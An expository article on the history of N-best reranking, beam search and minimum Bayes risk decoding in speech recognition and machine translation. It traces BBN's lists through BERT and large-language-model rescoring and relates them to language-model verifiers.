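# N-best reranking in speech recognition and machine translation, and its relation to language-model verifiers

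## Background: choosing among candidate outputs

N-best reranking is a method for improving the output of a system that produces text. The system generates N candidate outputs for one input, a second scorer grades them, and the candidate with the best grade becomes the answer. The candidates form the N-best list, usually ordered by the system's own scores. Speech researchers at the American company BBN were working with such lists around 1989, and translation researchers adopted the method later. In 2021 OpenAI applied the same method to school mathematics. A language model generated many solutions to each problem, and a second model, the "verifier", estimated which were correct.

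Speech and translation groups had been choosing from lists of candidate outputs for some thirty years before OpenAI's 2021 work on verifiers, which prompted the current debate over this history. People often describe verifiers as a product of alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend) that became a source of capability: researchers wanted a way to tell good outputs from bad ones, and what they built also made models better at mathematics. On that account, alignment research deserves some of the credit for the progress that followed, or some of the blame, for those who think progress is too fast. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of how language models produce text, calls reranking a classical approach from speech recognition and parsing (the analysis of sentence structure) that has recently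 found new uses, and lists OpenAI's verifier among them. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) places the newer work close to alignment, in a draft chapter titled "Post-training: Instruction Tuning, Alignment, and Test-Time Compute", where test-time compute means the computing a model uses to answer. How much credit alignment research deserves depends on which parts of the verifier were old, which takes some technical detail to settle.

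### How the systems score word sequences

A speech recogniser has to find the words behind a recording. The engineer Frederick Jelinek took over IBM's speech group in 1972, and Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, sets out the formula the group used. Write A for the sound and W for a string of words. The recogniser looks for the W with the highest P(W | A), the probability of the words given the sound. By Bayes' rule this equals P(A | W) × P(W) divided by P(A), and since P(A) is the same for every W, it drops out. That leaves two things to estimate:

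- P(A | W), the acoustic model: how likely this sound would be if someone spoke these words.
- P(W), the language model: how likely anyone is to say these words at all.

IBM's language model for natural speech was a trigram model, which estimates the probability of each word from the two words before it, using counts from a large body of text.

In 1987 the group started on translation with the same method. A French sentence F takes the place of the sound, an English sentence E takes the place of the words, and the system looks for the E that maximises P(F | E) × P(E). Jelinek calls the two formulas "identical except for a change in the letters". Ideas therefore first passed from speech recognition to translation within a single group, before either field made much use of reranking.

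Neural translation systems, which came decades later, do without the split. A single network takes the source sentence x and the words produced so far and gives a probability for every possible next word. The probability of a whole translation y is the product of these steps:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

A chatbot's language model works this way, with the user's prompt as x, and so do many current speech recognisers, with the sound as x. Strictly speaking, the units are tokens, which can be pieces of words. Multiplying many probabilities soon gives a number too small for a computer to represent accurately, so programs add their logarithms instead. The log of a probability is zero or negative, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the output.

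### Beam search and sampling

A model of this kind can score any output, but finding the output with the highest score is harder because there are so many possibilities. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) point out in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* that a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens already allows more translations of up to 20 words than there are atoms in the observable universe.

The crudest shortcut is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next word at every step. An early choice can make it miss a more probable sequence. Suppose "the" has probability 0.6 as the opening word and its best continuation has 0.3, while "a" has 0.4 and its best continuation has 0.9. Greedy decoding takes "the" and ends up with a sequence of probability 0.18, when starting with "a" would have given 0.36.

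Beam search keeps several partial outputs instead of committing to one. It starts from an empty output. At each step, it extends every partial output it has kept by every word in the vocabulary, adds the new word's log probability to the running total, and keeps only the best few (ten for a "beam size" of ten). It stops when the best of these has reached the end-of-sentence marker. The outputs it has kept form an N-best list, which takes no extra computation to produce.

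Sampling draws the next word at random according to the model's probabilities, rather than searching for the most probable output. The program adds the word to the text and repeats until it draws the end marker. Running this N times gives N independent candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. Near zero, the procedure becomes greedy decoding; at one, it follows the model's probabilities exactly; and at very high values, all words become about equally likely.

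Beam search produces candidates close to the model's highest-scoring outputs, and they tend to be less varied. Sampling produces more varied candidates but, as Welleck and colleagues explain, sometimes picks very unlikely words whose probability the model has overestimated, which makes the text incoherent. Reranking can still work if some of the other candidates are good.

### Why the most probable output is often not the best

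Researchers need a measure from outside the model to tell whether a probable output is also a good one. In speech recognition, that measure is the word error rate (WER). They align the recogniser's output with the correct transcript, count the words substituted, inserted and deleted, and divide by the number of words in the correct transcript. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example from a telephone call in which the correct transcript has 13 words and the recogniser made six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion, for a WER of 10/13, or 76.9%. Because insertions count, the rate can exceed 100%.

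A sentence can have many correct translations, so the standard measure for translation, BLEU, is less strict. It counts how many of the one- to four-word sequences in an output also occur in human translations of the same sentence, and penalizes outputs that are too short. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

The most probable translation can score very badly on BLEU. Stahlberg and Byrne built an exact search procedure, which is guaranteed to find the model's most probable output, often called the mode or the MAP (maximum a posteriori) output. They ran it on 2,169 English sentences with a neural system that translated into German. Beam search with a beam of ten scored 30.3 BLEU, while exact search scored 2.1. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Beam search missed the most probable output for 57.7% of the sentences, and the quality of its translations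 depended on those misses.

Each additional word multiplies a translation's probability by a number below one. If a decent translation has 25 words and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of about 0.00013. An empty translation with a probability of 0.0002 scores higher, even though the model would produce it only once in 5,000 tries. The obvious fix is to divide the log score by the length. Stahlberg and Byrne also tried this, on the roughly half of the test set where their search was fast enough. Exact search then reached 36.4 BLEU, slightly below the 37.0 of plain beam search.

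Welleck and colleagues borrow the example of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The most probable result of 100 flips is 100 heads, but its probability is only about 6 in 10³⁰, and nearly all real runs are a roughly even mix of heads and tails. Good translations are like the mixed runs in that there are a great many of them, each with very little probability.

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, measured how widely neural translation systems spread probability across possible translations. They drew 1,000 samples per sentence from systems for three language pairs. On ordinary test data, the distinct translations among those samples covered between 6.9% and 9.1% of the total probability for English and German, and less than 1% for Nepali and Sinhala, which had little training data. The beam search output was missing from the 1,000 samples for more than half of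 the English and German test sentences.

Researchers disagree about where the fault lies. Stahlberg and Byrne blame the model, which they think fails to capture the need for a translation to preserve the source's meaning. Eikema and Aziz blame the practice of choosing the model's single most probable output, since samples from the model match human translations fairly well in length and word choice. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees with Eikema and Aziz that the whole distribution should be judged, but looks for what causes the bad modes and for ways to use high-probability outputs anyway. On either view, the model's own score is a poor basis for the final choice, so the dispute matters less for reranking.

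How well beam search works depends on the task. A narrow beam does well at translation, but in open-ended writing, *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) found that beam search gives bland or incoherent text that gets stuck in loops. Older speech recognisers used trigram models, which predict each word from only the previous two, so they could give a good score to a sentence whose beginning and end don't fit together.

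### Generator, list and chooser

Reranking systems in all these fields have the same three parts: a generator that produces candidates, a list that holds them, and a chooser that scores each complete candidate and picks one. The generator may be a speech recogniser, a translation system or a language model.

A better scorer can sometimes be built into the generator, so that a single search is enough. But a search scores an enormous number of fragments, so a scorer that is slow or needs to see the whole sentence is hard to use there. Scoring a hundred finished sentences takes far less computation. *Re-Ranking*, a survey page on statistical translation, describes the method as a second decoding pass that allows more features or a different decision rule. Plain text is also much more plentiful than transcribed recordings, so, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, a language model trained on text alone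 can usually improve a recogniser's list at least slightly.

This approach can fail because the list contains no good candidate or because the chooser fails to select one. Researchers separate these failures with an oracle, the candidate in the list that scores best when judged against the correct answer. Real systems don't have that answer, so the oracle's score is an upper limit on what any chooser could achieve with that list. Eikema and Aziz computed it for German-to-English test sentences using METEOR, a metric related to BLEU that works better on single sentences. A single random sample scored 26.6 on average, beam search scored 39.4, and the oracle choice from 30 samples scored 41.0. So 30 mediocre samples usually included one better than the beam search output, "if we knew how to choose" it, as they put it.

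When answers are either right or wrong, the corresponding measure is coverage, the share of problems for which at least one candidate is correct. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a language model try to fix the software bugs in the SWE-bench Lite test set. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt per bug, and 56% in at least one of 250 attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so a model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses the term "average success rate" after k attempts instead, because "coverage" suggests that a model either can or can't solve a problem.

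High coverage helps only to the extent that the selection method can find the good candidates. Automatic tests can identify a working bug fix, but there is often no such test for a summary or a mathematical argument in ordinary prose. In place of a test, language-model researchers use two kinds of trained scorer. A verifier takes a problem and a candidate solution and estimates the probability that the solution is correct. A reward model predicts how highly people would rate an output, even if it can't be judged correct or incorrect. Best-of-N sampling generates N outputs and keeps the one that the chosen scorer rates highest. Both kinds of scorer are imperfect, and a longer list gives more chances for a bad output to score well by accident. Over-optimisation occurs when selection favours high scores so strongly that true quality stops improving or falls.

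A system can also choose an output without a trained scorer by comparing the candidates with one another, as in minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes MBR decoding as choosing the output with the lowest expected error instead of the highest probability. The other candidates are used in place of the unknown correct answer.

### A small example

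Suppose a recogniser produces three transcripts, A, B and C, with log scores of −10, −11 and −12. From these scores alone, it would output A. A separate language model scores the same transcripts at −8, −5 and −7. The simplest way to combine the models is to add their scores for each transcript.

| Candidate | Recogniser score | Language-model score | Total, weight 1 | Total, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
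| A | −10 | −8 | **−18** | **−11.6** |
| B | −11 | −5 | **−16** | **−12.0** |
| C | −12 | −7 | **−19** | **−13.4** |

The recogniser scores A slightly higher than B, but the language model scores B much higher than A, so B overtakes A when the two scores are weighted equally. The scores are natural logarithms, so a gap of 1 means a factor of about 2.7 and a gap of 3 a factor of about 20.

The two scores do not need equal weights. If the language-model score is multiplied by a weight λ before it is added, A scores −10 − 8λ and B scores −11 − 5λ, so B wins when λ is above one third. At λ = 0.2, the language model has too little weight to change the result, and A still ranks first. A weighted sum of this kind is a log-linear model. Real systems may add more terms, such as a correction for length, and developers choose the weights by testing them on data not used in training.

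B beats C on both scores, so no positive weight can rank C first. If C is the correct transcript, an oracle would pick it from the list, but tuning the weight won't make the system choose it. The system needs a third score based on information the first two don't capture.

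## BBN's N-best lists and the use of stronger language models in speech recognition

BBN built spoken language systems, which have to work out what a request means as well as which words it contains. Several kinds of knowledge help with this, but some take far more computation to use than others. A table of which words tend to follow which is small and fast to use, while a full description of English syntax is large and slow, and its rules often connect words that are far apart. Using all of this knowledge in a single search would have taken far too long.

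Chow and Schwartz, in *The N-Best Algorithm* (1989), proposed ordering these "knowledge sources" by how much they narrow the choice relative to the computation they need. The fast, informative ones run first and produce the N most likely whole sentences, so the slower ones have to rescore or filter only those. Because the list is ordinary text, a team working on syntax could use a speech team's list without knowing how the recogniser worked.

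### How the N-best algorithm works

Recognisers of the period used hidden Markov models, in which each word is a chain of states that stand for successive parts of its sound. The recogniser processes the recording in very short slices and, at each slice, updates the probability of having reached each state. To find the single best sentence, it needs to keep only the most probable word sequence that reaches each state. It therefore discards any other sequence that reaches the same state, even if that sequence is almost as probable.

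Chow and Schwartz changed what the program does at each state:

- It keeps a separate record for every different sequence of words that leads there.
- If two paths contain the same words and differ only in timing, it adds their probabilities together.
- It drops any record whose probability falls too far below the best one at that state, and keeps at most N.

The records that remain at the end of the recording form the N-best list. As long as the pruning isn't too harsh, these are the N most probable sentences. The method needs at least N times the memory at each state, but the computation grew only with the square root of N, so a list four times as long took about twice the computation.

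Reranking can pick the correct sentence only if it is on the list, so Chow and Schwartz checked where it ranked for 215 test sentences. With a simple statistical grammar, which left the recogniser about as uncertain as a free choice among 100 words, the average rank was 1.8, and 99% of the correct sentences were in the top 24. With no grammar, about 20% were missing even from lists of 100. The first pass therefore needed a language model, but a weak one was enough.

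One of their sample lists came from the spoken command "Set chart switch resolution to high". The first six candidates all had the form "Set … resolution to …" and differed in two places:

| Rank | After "Set" | Last word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | charts which | five |
| 2 | charts which | high |
| 3 | charts which | on |
| 4 | chart switch | five |
| 5 (correct) | chart switch | high |
| 6 | chart switch | on |

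A syntax component could reject the first three, which aren't English. The fourth, "Set chart switch resolution to five", is grammatical, so only a component with information about the possible settings could reject it. Chow and Schwartz recognised that if a wrong candidate ranks above the right one and passes every later test, no amount of extra searching will help.

The table also shows why long sentences are difficult. Two confusions, one with two options and one with three, make six candidates, and every further confusion multiplies that number. Schwartz and Austin, in *Efficient, High-Performance Algorithms for N-Best Search* (1990), therefore looked for a method that needed less computation. Their program kept separate records only when the previous word differed, which meant three to six records per state instead of 20 to 100. On 300 test sentences, 4% of its 100-best lists lacked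 the correct sentence. It did about as well as the exact algorithm with roughly a tenth of the computation. A cruder shortcut, which kept only one record per state inside each word, missed the correct sentence 8% of the time.

### Adding a second recogniser's score

The second scorer doesn't have to be about language. Boston University had an acoustic model that scored each speech sound as a whole instead of slice by slice. It was more detailed than BBN's hidden Markov model but much too slow to search with. Ostendorf, Kannan and colleagues, in *Integration of Diverse Recognition Methodologies Through Reevaluation of N-Best Sentence Hypotheses* (1991), got around this by running it on just 20 candidates per sentence from BBN's recogniser. They then ranked the candidates by a weighted sum:

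score = w₁ × (BBN acoustic score) + w₂ × (grammar score) + w₃ × (number of words) + w₄ × (number of phonemes) + w₅ × (Boston acoustic score)

This is a log-linear model with five terms. Phonemes are the individual speech sounds, and the two counts correct for length.

To set the weights, the researchers looked at r(i), the rank of the correct answer for sentence i, and minimised a generalised mean of these ranks over all S sentences:

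m = [ (1/S) × Σ r(i)ᵖ ]^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average rank. As p goes to minus infinity, the measure depends only on how often the correct sentence comes first. They used p = −1, which is close to the second case because moving a correct sentence from second place to first changes 1/r by 0.5, while moving one from twentieth to tenth changes it by only 0.05. The numerical search for the weights tended to stop at poor solutions, so they ran it from several starting points.

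On a test set from February 1989, BBN's recogniser put the correct sentence first 71.3% of the time. Rescoring the list with the same acoustic model and new weights raised this to 75.7%, and adding the Boston model raised it to 79.3%, so more than half of the total gain came without the Boston model. The correct sentence was among the 20 candidates 98% of the time, so better rescoring could still have improved accuracy considerably.

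Those figures are somewhat optimistic, since the weights were tuned on the same sentences. On the February 1991 benchmark, with weights from the 1989 set, adding the Boston model left the share of correct sentences at 73.0% and raised the word error rate slightly, from 5.3% to 5.6%. Overfitting doesn't fully explain this result, because the benchmark test also used a different grammar to make the lists, left grammar scores out of the sum and used a simpler version of the Boston model. Under the same conditions, the 1989 sentences improved only from 69.7% to 70.0%, even though the weights were tuned on them. The simpler Boston model had reached 78.8% on those sentences when the lists came from a statistical grammar, so the change of grammar probably mattered more than the tuning.

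BBN had more success with a neural network as the second model. Austin, Zavaliagkos and colleagues, in *Improving State-of-the-Art Continuous Speech Recognition Systems Using the N-Best Paradigm* (1992), trained a network to recognise whole speech sounds, partly on the recogniser's wrong candidates, and applied it to 20-best lists. The combined system cut the word error rate from 3.8% to 3.0% on an independent test set. On the development set, the network alone had an error rate of 9.0%, against 3.5% for the hidden Markov model, but combining their scores reduced it to 2.8%, presumably because the two models made different mistakes. With only four candidates per list, the combined error rate was 2.9%.

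The gain varied across test sets. In *A Hybrid Neural Net System for State-of-the-Art Continuous Speech Recognition*, Zavaliagkos, Zhao and colleagues tested a later version on the February 1991 benchmark and reduced the word error rate from 3.4% to 2.7%. On two sets from September 1992, which proved much harder, the error rate fell only from 6.0% to 5.5%, and the researchers wrote that they were "baffled".

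### Larger vocabularies and missing sentences

BBN also used its lists to apply better language models. The first pass used a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it, and a trigram model then rescored the listed candidates. Schwartz, Anastasakos and colleagues tested this in *Comparative Experiments on Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (1993) on spoken questions about air travel, with a vocabulary of about 2,000 words. Rescoring 100 candidates with the trigram model cut word errors by 40%.

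For many of those recordings, the correct sentence wasn't on the list. To measure how many errors this caused, they added it by hand and ran the trigram model again. Errors fell by only another 7%, and even that overstates the improvement, because they didn't add the wrong sentences that the recogniser had ranked between the hundredth candidate and the correct one. The loss from missing sentences was also small for newspaper text with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but it was significant with 20,000 words and long sentences.

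*Is N-Best Dead?* (Nguyen, Schwartz and colleagues, 1994) reports that, for many sentences in the 20,000-word task, the correct transcription was missing from the N-best list but would have beaten every candidate on it. BBN replaced the early list with a lattice, a network of alternative words in which each path is a possible sentence. With ten branches at each point, a lattice for a 20-word sentence contains 10²⁰ candidates.

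At first, the lattice system was slightly worse than the old one. The correct sentence was now available far more often, but so were countless wrong sentences that outscored everything on the old list, and the search often chose one of those. A scorer that works well enough for 100 candidates may not be accurate enough for 10²⁰. After the researchers retuned the weights, the lattice gave 5% fewer word errors than the 100-best list, a much smaller improvement than they had hoped for.

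A much smaller increase in list length had already raised the error in BBN's air-travel system. Its language-understanding program went down the list until it reached a sentence that it could turn into a database query. Kubala, Barry and colleagues reported in *BBN BYBLOS and HARC February 1992 ATIS Benchmark Results* a weighted error of 64.2 with one candidate, 56.9 with five and 59.0 with 20. As the program went further down the list, it became more likely to accept a sentence that made sense but that the speaker had not said.

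BBN concluded that it had lost little accuracy by using N-best lists, and it kept using them, now at the end of the lattice search. Some models still needed too much computation to use anywhere else, including the Boston model and BBN's neural network, which each reduced errors by about 10%. A four-gram language model cut errors on the air-travel task by 8%. Applying it to a list took almost no computing time, whereas building it into the lattice would have made the lattice enormous. With lists, the researchers could also retune the weights in seconds or minutes instead of days, and send candidates to groups that had no recogniser of their own.

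### Neural language models

Trigram and four-gram models use only the last few words. A recurrent neural network keeps a set of numbers that it updates after every word, so in principle a word at the start of a sentence can affect the prediction at the end. This dependence on earlier words makes the network awkward to use in a search. If two partial sentences end in the same two words, a trigram model predicts the same continuations for both, and the search can merge them. A recurrent network's predictions for the two can differ, so the search has to score each one separately.

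In *Recurrent neural network based language model*, Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues (2010) avoided the problem by rescoring 100-best lists for readings from the Wall Street Journal with a mixture of recurrent networks and an ordinary five-gram model. When both kinds of model were trained on the same 6.4 million words, the mixture reduced the word error rate on the development set from 13.5% to 11.1%. For a harder comparison, they trained the five-gram model on 37 million words. On the evaluation set, its word error rate was 17.2% alone and 15.5% when combined with three networks. The oracle error rate for those lists was 9.5%, so the networks closed just over a fifth of the gap between the five-gram model and the oracle.

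Mikolov and colleagues acknowledged that a mediocre recogniser is easy to improve, and went on to test a state-of-the-art system for transcribing meetings, this time rescoring lattices. The system's language model was trained on well over a billion words of text. Networks trained on 5.4 million words still reduced the error rate from 24.1% to 22.8%.

Recurrent networks eventually became fast enough to use in the first pass. Huang, Zweig and Dumoulin (2014) at Microsoft stored intermediate results and ran the network only on words that a simpler model had already scored as likely. On voice searches, accuracy was about the same as with lattice rescoring.

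A first pass can't use every kind of scorer, though. Masked language models such as BERT learn to fill in a missing word from the words on both sides of it, so they need the whole sentence. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, turned them into rescorers by hiding each word in turn and adding up the log probabilities of the hidden words:

PLL(W) = Σ log P(wₜ | all the other words in W)

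PLL stands for pseudo-log-likelihood. It is "pseudo" because the sum is not the log probability of the sentence. For example, a left-to-right model gives the "Buenos" in "Buenos Aires" a low probability in most sentences, because few of them mention the city. A masked model also uses the word "Aires", so it gives "Buenos" a probability close to 1. The masked model's total therefore depends less on how unusual the subject is and more on how well the words fit together.

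Salazar and colleagues applied this to 100-best lists from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. They added the masked model's score to the recogniser's, with a weight tuned on separate data. On the easier test set, the recogniser alone had a word error rate of 7.26%. RoBERTa, a masked model, reduced it to 5.05%, and GPT-2, a left-to-right model of similar size, reduced it to 5.30%. The oracle error rate was 2.81%, so RoBERTa closed about half of the gap between the recogniser and the oracle. RoBERTa had much more training text than GPT-2, but BERT also beat GPT-2 despite having less.

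As the paper points out, rescoring needs only one number for each finished sentence, and the number doesn't have to be a probability. The designer can use almost any score, but it should grow with sentence length in the same way as the recogniser's score. Otherwise, no single weight will suit both short and long sentences.

Recognisers have improved a great deal since then, but an outside language model can still help. In *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap*, Novosad (2026) generated up to 128 candidates per recording with a small modern recogniser. On the harder LibriSpeech development set, the recogniser's ordinary output had an error rate of 6.02%. Choosing the most accurate candidate for each recording would have reduced this to 3.53%, the oracle error rate. Novosad tried eleven ways to find the better candidates using the recogniser's own probabilities and internal features, including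 a trained predictor, but none gave a statistically significant improvement with lists of 16.

Longer lists also made the recogniser's scores less reliable for ranking candidates. Their correlation with the actual error rates weakened from −0.57 with four candidates to −0.27 with 128, where −1 would be a perfect ranking. RoBERTa's scores lost much less reliability. When Novosad used them to choose the candidate with the lowest expected error, the error rate on a separate test set fell from 5.96% to 5.42%. One of the eleven failed methods had used the same decision rule with the recogniser's probabilities, so the improvement came from what RoBERTa had learned about language. The method helped in 11 of 13 test conditions. It failed with extremely loud background noise, which made the candidates very poor, and on a set where the ordinary output was already as good as anything on the list for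 91.5% of the recordings.

### Large language models as choosers and rewriters

Large language models can rescore a list in the same way as earlier, smaller ones. *Cached LLM Probability Retrieval for Speech Recognition* (2026) explains that this is still useful because many users work with a finished recogniser, such as OpenAI's Whisper, that they can't retrain but can get a list of candidates from. Running a large model on every candidate takes a lot of computation, so the paper proposes computing the model's probabilities in advance and looking them up during recognition.

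*Jev Matches 7B Language Models for Speech-Neuroprosthesis Rescoring* (2026) applies rescoring to candidates decoded from brain signals instead of sound. The system records attempted speech through 256 electrodes over the speech areas of the motor cortex. A decoder turns the signals into 100 candidate sentences, ranked by a weighted sum of two scores. On 1,397 validation sentences, 89% of the lists contained the correct sentence, and the oracle error rate was 2.5%. On the test data, the error rate before rescoring was 8.09%. The experiments use language models with about 7 billion parameters in two ways. The traditional method scores each candidate separately by its average log probability. The other method puts the whole list into a prompt and uses the probability that the model assigns to each candidate's label.

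A model that takes the whole list as input can also generate a new sentence. Researchers call this generative error correction and have been trying it with large language models since 2023. *HyPoradise* (2023) provided a public benchmark of N-best lists with correct transcripts. At Apple, Kang, Van Gysel and Siu, in *Transformer-based Model for ASR N-Best Rescoring and Rewriting*, built one model for voice assistants that both rescores the list and rewrites it. It did better than a version that only rescored, and cut word errors by up to 8.6% on average compared with the recogniser alone.

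Hao, Amooie and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?*, directly compared choosing a candidate with rewriting the transcript. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 the five best candidates for each recording in West Frisian, which has about 400,000 speakers in the north of the Netherlands. In one sentence, the speaker said "der wiene mar" ("there were only"). All five candidates began with "de" instead of "der", and none contained "mar", but GPT-5.1 wrote the sentence correctly without access to the recording.

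Many of the public test sentences come from Wikipedia, so GPT-5.1 might simply have memorised them. To rule this out, Hao and colleagues recorded four speakers reading from a storybook with no online edition and from sentences written for the study. The word error rates, in percent, were:

| Method | Public text | Unpublished text |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser alone | 13.5 | 21.1 |
| Trigram model used in the search | 12.1 | 19.2 |
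| Oracle for the five candidates | 9.6 | 18.0 |
| GPT-5.1 rewriting | 8.9 | 13.8 |

When GPT-5.1 had to choose one of the five candidates, its error rate on the public text was 12.1%, no better than the trigram model. When it could rewrite them, it beat the oracle. The rewriting figures are the best of five prompt versions on each test set, so they slightly overstate its performance, but the margin on the unpublished text is far too large for that to explain it. The oracle limits any method that picks from the list, but a rewriter is a second generator that uses the list as evidence of what the speaker said.

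Rewriting only works if the model has a good command of the language. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model, produced slightly worse transcripts of the public text than the recogniser did, whether it chose a candidate from the list or rewrote the transcript. On the same text, GPT-5.1 corrected 1,751 errors, left 2,115 and added 422 new ones.

A model that chooses from an N-best list can output only sentences that the recogniser has matched to the sound. A model that rewrites the list can produce a fluent sentence the speaker never said, which readers may find harder to notice than an obvious recognition error. *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (2025) splits the correction into smaller steps, with repeated passes and checks on the model's confidence, to reduce this risk.

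## Minimum Bayes risk decoding in speech recognition and statistical translation

Most of the rescoring systems described so far add a second model and output the candidate with the highest combined score. In the late 1990s, speech researchers tried changing the selection rule instead. The most probable sentence has the best chance of being entirely correct, but evaluators count wrong words, and a different sentence can have the fewest expected wrong words.

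### Deriving the rule

Suppose a system has to output some candidate y′ for an input x without knowing the correct answer. Write L(y, y′) for the loss, the number of word errors in y′ if the correct answer is y. If p(y | x) is the probability that y is correct, the expected loss of y′, also called its risk, is

R(y′) = Σ L(y, y′) × p(y | x), summed over all possible answers y.

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding outputs the y′ with the lowest risk R. Goel, Kumar and Byrne (2004), in *Segmental Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Automatic Speech Recognition*, start from a recogniser's average loss over every recording it might receive. Its output for one recording does not affect its loss on another, so choosing the lowest-risk output for each recording minimises the average.

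The ordinary rule of choosing the most probable output is a special case. Let the loss be 0 if y′ matches the correct answer exactly and 1 otherwise. The risk is then the total probability of all the other answers:

R(y′) = 1 − p(y′ | x)

This is lowest for the most probable output, which is therefore the right choice if a sentence with one wrong word is as bad as a sentence with ten. (If only the final answers of sampled solutions have to match, the same loss leads to majority voting, which language-model researchers took up much later.)

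Using word errors as the loss can change which candidate is chosen. For example, among three candidates, A might differ from both B and C by three words, while B and C differ from each other by one.

| Candidate | Probability | Errors if A is correct | Errors if B is correct | Errors if C is correct | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.80 |
| B | 0.35 | 3 | 0 | 1 | **1.45** |
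| C | 0.25 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.55 |

B's risk, for example, is 0.40 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.45. A is the most probable candidate, but B and C are nearly the same sentence and together have 60% of the probability, so B is the safer choice. MBR decoding also rarely outputs the empty translations that exact search finds, because an empty translation has no words in common with the other candidates and so has a very high expected error.

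The output with the fewest expected word errors doesn't have to be on the N-best list. *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding and System Combination* (Xu, Povey and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with three possible sentences: "A B C" with probability 0.4, and "A D X" and "A D Y" with 0.3 each. The first has 1.2 expected word errors and the others have 1.1 each. The sentence "A D C" has 1.0, because it differs from each of the three by one word. But the model gives it a probability of zero, so it is a poor choice for anyone who needs the whole sentence to be right.

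### When the rule changes the output

If the most probable sentence has a probability of at least one half, MBR decoding with word errors as the loss will choose it too. To see why, suppose the system switches to another sentence that differs from it by d words. The switch adds d errors if the most probable sentence was correct, and removes at most d if some other sentence was. The first case is at least as likely as the second, so the switch can't reduce the expected error.

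Schlüter, Nussbaum-Thom and Ney (2010), in *On the relation of Bayes Risk, Word Error, and Word Posteriors*, measured how often this happens, using lists of 10,000 candidates. The top candidate had a probability of at least one half for 77% of sentences from the Wall Street Journal, and the decision rules they compared disagreed on only 4.2% of sentences. Minimising expected word error cut the error rate on those 4.2% from 16.6% to 13.2%, but only from 3.95% to 3.78% over the whole test set. Speeches from the European Parliament came in much longer segments, and the rules disagreed on 21% of the Spanish segments and 27% of the English ones. The overall error rate still fell only slightly, from 9.63% to 9.49% in Spanish and from 9.77% to 9.67% in English.

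The result also depends on how the system turns scores into probabilities. Multiplying every log score by the same positive number never changes which candidate ranks first, so the scale doesn't affect an ordinary recogniser's output, but it can change which candidate has the lowest risk in MBR decoding. Tripling the log scores in the example above changes the probabilities of A, B and C to 0.52, 0.35 and 0.13, which gives A the lowest risk. Developers therefore have to tune the scale on separate data, much as they tune the weights of a log-linear model.

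### Expected word error over N-best lists

Stolcke, Konig and Weintraub (1997), in *Explicit Word Error Minimization in N-best List Rescoring*, applied the rule to speech recognition. Their program rescales the scores on an N-best list into probabilities that add up to one, computes each candidate's expected word error against all the others, and outputs the candidate with the lowest expected error. They reported better recognition on two collections of spontaneous speech. They expected the method to help most where error rates are high, because the sentence most likely to be entirely correct is then less likely to be the one with the fewest errors.

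The list supplies the candidates and is also used to estimate their errors. Xu and colleagues recount that the chosen candidate was usually among the top ten, so a short list of candidates was enough, but estimating the errors well required a long list. The length needed grows very quickly with sentence length, as with BBN's lists.

Goel and Byrne (1999), in *Task dependent loss functions in speech recognition*, moved from lists to lattices, networks of alternative words that BBN had also adopted. They used A* search, which extends the most promising partial sentence first and can stop once no unfinished sentence could do better. On telephone conversations from the Switchboard collection, the search gave "modest but significant" reductions in word error compared with N-best rescoring, for about the same amount of computation. They also argued that the loss should match the task. In work published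 in 2000, they chose transcripts for a program that finds the names of people and places, using the program's accuracy measure instead of word errors. The program then found the names more accurately.

### Consensus: choosing word by word

A lattice holds far too many sentences to compare in pairs. Word error also makes shortcuts difficult, because one extra word near the start of a sentence can change how everything after it lines up with another sentence. In 2000, Mangu, Brill and Stolcke, in *Finding consensus in speech recognition*, got around this by lining up all the sentences in the lattice once, instead of separately for each pair. Their program works in five steps:

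1. It computes the probability of each word in the lattice by adding up the probabilities of all the paths that pass through it.
2. It removes words with a probability below 0.001.
3. It merges copies of the same word that overlap in time.
4. It groups different words that compete for the same place, starting with the most probable and similar-sounding ones, until every word belongs to one position in a single sequence.
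5. At each position, it outputs the most probable word, or nothing if "no word" is the most probable option.

Mangu and colleagues called the sequence of positions a confusion network and the output the consensus hypothesis. Once the words are lined up, the expected number of errors is the sum of the expected errors at each position, so the program can minimise the errors at each position separately.

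In one of their examples, the speaker said "I'm doing fine". The recogniser's most probable candidate, with a probability of 0.16, was "I do inside", which gets all three words wrong. But several less probable candidates shared words with each other. Summed over the ten-best list, "by" had a probability of 0.45 in first position, "doing" had 0.49 in second and "fine" had 0.28 in third. The resulting sentence, "by doing fine", has only one error, although its probability as a whole sentence was 0.11.

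Mangu and colleagues compared their method with the N-best method of 1997, which they ran with up to 300 candidates. The word error rates, in percent, were:

| Method | Switchboard, set 1 | Switchboard, set 2 | Broadcast news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable sentence | 38.5 | 42.9 | 33.1 |
| Lowest expected error, N-best list | 37.9 | 42.3 | 33.0 |
| Consensus, lattice | 37.3 | 41.6 | 32.5 |

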